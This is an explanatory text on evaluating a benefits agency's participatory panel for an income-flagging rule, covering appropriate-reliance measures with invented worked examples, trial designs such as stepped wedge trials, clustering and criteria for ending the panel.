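### When more acceptance makes decisions worse

A better measure is appropriate reliance, the share of outputs that users rightly accept or reject.

Suppose the heating agency has a rule that flags claims whose income figure looks wrong. A caseworker accepts a flag by asking the claimant for a payslip and rejects it by closing the flag. A flag is warranted if the figure really is wrong. The table shows the same 1,000 claims in three invented situations.

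| | At first | After participation, rule unchanged | After the rule is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| **Warranted flags** | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| **Warranted flags accepted** | 150 | 180 | 170 |
| **Unwarranted flags accepted** | 250 | 420 | 70 |
| **Unwarranted flags rejected** | 550 | 380 | 140 |
| **Acceptance rate** | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| **Appropriate responses** | 70% | 56% | 77.5% |

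In both of the later situations, the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60% and the override rate falls from 60% to 40%. An agency that reported only these rates would claim equal success in both. But with the rule unchanged, appropriate responses fall from 700 to 560 out of 1,000 (70% to 56%), because caseworkers accept 30 more warranted flags and 170 more unwarranted ones. With the repaired rule, 310 of 400 responses (77.5%) are appropriate.

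The repaired rule no longer flags 600 of the original 1,000 claims. It is right about 590 of them and misses wrong incomes in the other 10. With the 310 appropriate responses, that makes 900 claims handled correctly. If the agency looked only at flags, it would overlook both the 590 needless flags that the repair removed and the 10 errors that nobody will now see.

Even 900 out of 1,000 doesn't show which situation is best, because the two kinds of error differ in how much harm they do. Compared with eager caseworkers and the old rule, the repair spares 350 claimants a needless request for a payslip but leaves 10 more wrong incomes uncorrected, which is 35 requests avoided for each additional error. If such an error costs a pensioner €60 a month, the agency might reasonably prefer to send the requests.

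A fixed policy of ignoring every flag would produce 80% appropriate responses under the old rule, more than the caseworkers achieved in either situation. Under the repaired rule it would produce only 52.5%, so the caseworkers' judgement now does better than that policy.

### Accepting too much or choosing badly

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should separate the error of following advice too often or too rarely from the error of following it in the wrong cases. They calculate how well an ideal user would do if she had to accept the same number of outputs as the real user.

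This simple version assumes that nobody would have asked for a payslip without a flag, and that every file contains enough information to judge the flag. The caseworkers at first accept 400 flags and get 700 responses right. An ideal user who also had to accept 400 would choose all 200 warranted flags and 200 unwarranted ones, and get 800 responses right. So 100 of the caseworkers' 300 errors come from choosing the wrong flags, and the other 200 come from accepting too many.

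After participation with the old rule, the caseworkers accept 600 flags. An ideal user who accepted that many would get 600 responses right, and the caseworkers get 560. Now 400 of their errors come from accepting too many flags and only 40 from choosing poorly which ones to accept. They need to know that four flags in five are unwarranted, and lessons in how to read a file would hardly help them.

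Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show how the same tendency can raise a score. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, with explanations. The second group followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). It still made correct decisions more often (66.9% against 61.8%) because most of the advice was right.

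The evidence that people rejected wrong advice less often is weaker than the evidence that they accepted correct advice more often, because the study's four groups didn't differ significantly when the advice was wrong. But the study found no sign that the fuller display helped people tell good advice from bad. An agency should therefore report separate acceptance rates for warranted and unwarranted flags, as well as the combined score.

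*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments used roughly the one above. Another ten counted only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the advice, which excludes lucky agreement. The last two measured whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The agency could use the second, stricter definition on a small sample by having caseworkers record their own view before they see the flag.

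Claimants respond to refusals rather than accepting or rejecting flags. A claimant responds appropriately if she contests a wrong refusal or leaves a correct one alone. To estimate how often claimants respond appropriately, the agency has to check a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones.

### Who decides what was warranted?

All these scores depend on someone judging each case correctly. The panel shouldn't judge the cases, because its members would be evaluating their own rule. Two independent reviewers could judge each claim without knowing what the caseworker did or which version of the rule was in use. Hospital reviewers have done this fairly consistently. In the review of 23 studies, their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

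Reviewers should judge the flag and the response separately, as *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) did for alerts and overrides. They also need to check claims the rule didn't flag. If 600 such claims contain 10 errors, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in three.

### Separating three causes

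Suppose trust and appropriate reliance both rise after a group of caseworkers helps revise the flagging rule. The cause could be taking part, the better rule, or hearing that colleagues took part.

To test the effect of taking part, the agency could choose participants by lot from a pool of volunteers. It would then survey those who were chosen and those who weren't, while both groups use the same rule and know about the review. Those who weren't chosen may be disappointed, which would exaggerate the benefit of taking part, so the agency should promise them a place in the next round and measure everyone's trust before the draw.

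Testing the other two causes requires teams in which nobody took part. A factorial design would randomly assign each of these teams the old or the repaired rule, with or without a notice that says "Caseworkers help to review the rules behind these flags." The notice is true under either rule. Comparing the two rules shows the effect of the repair, and comparing teams with and without the notice shows the effect of hearing that caseworkers participate. The design also shows whether the notice makes people accept more unwarranted flags.

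If every office will get the repaired rule eventually, the agency can stagger its introduction instead. Researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, describe how organisers introduce a change to one group after another in random order until everyone has it. Here the agency could introduce the repair and the notice at different times:

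| Offices | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Old rule, no notice | Repaired rule, no notice | Repaired rule and notice |
| **Group B** | Old rule, no notice | Old rule and notice | Repaired rule and notice |
| **Group C** | Old rule, no notice | Old rule, no notice | Repaired rule and notice |

Between April and June, comparing A with C shows the effect of the repair, and comparing B with C shows the effect of the notice. The agency should rely on these same-month comparisons because, if it only compared A's results before and after April, a change in the tax office's data that spring could look like an effect of the new rule. Not every trial deals with this well. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found that only six of ten completed analyses reported how the outcome changed over time.

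Delaying a repair also needs a justification. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that there is no ethical case for making some groups wait for a change that people already know is beneficial if the main purpose is to measure its effect. Staggering the change is easier to defend if the agency can't train every office at once. If a rule wrongly refuses people money, the agency should repair it everywhere as soon as it can, and test only the notice.

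### Volunteers, teams and time

Comparing panel members with other claimants would mislead even if the survey were perfect. Members might average 5.1 on the trust scale after a year and other claimants 4.3, but if the averages were 5.0 and 4.2 before the panel first met, the 0.8-point gap was there from the start. The comparison would also mislead if sceptical members resigned and the final survey left them out, so the agency should try to survey everyone who won a place.

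Caseworkers in one team share a manager and talk to each other, so their answers aren't independent. To allow for this clustering when teams are of equal size, statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the team's size and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. With 400 caseworkers in teams of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, this gives 400 ÷ 1.9, so the survey is only about as precise as a survey of 210 people whose answers are independent. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* found that only 59 of the 71 trial reports that gave a sample-size calculation allowed for clustering.

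The number of people also limits which effects the agency can detect. With 60 people in each of four groups, Mishra and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points when they combined groups, but a difference between two single groups had to be about 5.9 points to be as detectable. Their participants worked alone, so an agency whose staff work in teams would need more people. It would need even more to show that the notice works differently under the two rules.

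A survey in the first month could show an effect that has gone by the sixth, because caseworkers may examine flags more carefully for a few weeks while the rule is new or because they know someone is watching. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies use fixed measures and few follow how reliance develops, so there is little evidence on how long such effects last. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed also used novices, who had no old habits to return to.

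Slow changes are even easier to miss. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. That is about half a percentage point a year, too little for a three-month trial to detect. The agency could repeat the three-question trust scale every quarter and have reviewers check a new sample of claims each time. A follow-up of at least a year would also include the January changes to the income limit.

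### When to change or end the arrangement

The agency should decide in advance which results would make it change or end the panel, because people who have worked hard on something can usually find a reason to continue. These signs would justify action:

| Sign | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| **People accept more results, but fewer of their responses are appropriate** | Stop promoting the panel, tell users how often the rule is wrong and repair the rule |
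| **A revised rule misses more serious cases than the old one** | Restore the old rule at once and find out why testing didn't reveal the problem |
| **Trust rises only among members, and errors don't fall** | Change who takes part or what they may change, and end the panel if a second year brings the same result |
| **The agency rejects nearly every proposal** | Give the panel real authority over some rules, or stop saying that claimants help to maintain them |
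| **Fewer people contest refusals, but as many refusals are wrong** | Tell claimants the error rate and contact those whom the agency may have wrongly refused |
| **Ordinary staff reviews find and repair as many faults at lower cost** | Keep the staff reviews and use the panel only for choices about who should get money |

Each sign needs a threshold. For instance, the agency could suspend a revised rule if appropriate responses fall by five percentage points in two successive quarters. It should act sooner if reviewers find even a few people losing money they are owed.

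The list excludes flat or falling trust because the panel may still have made wrong refusals less common or revealed a real fault.

If the agency ends the panel, caseworkers and claimants will still need somewhere to report bad rules and a named official who has to answer those reports. The agency should also publish why it ended the panel and what happened to the proposals still open.
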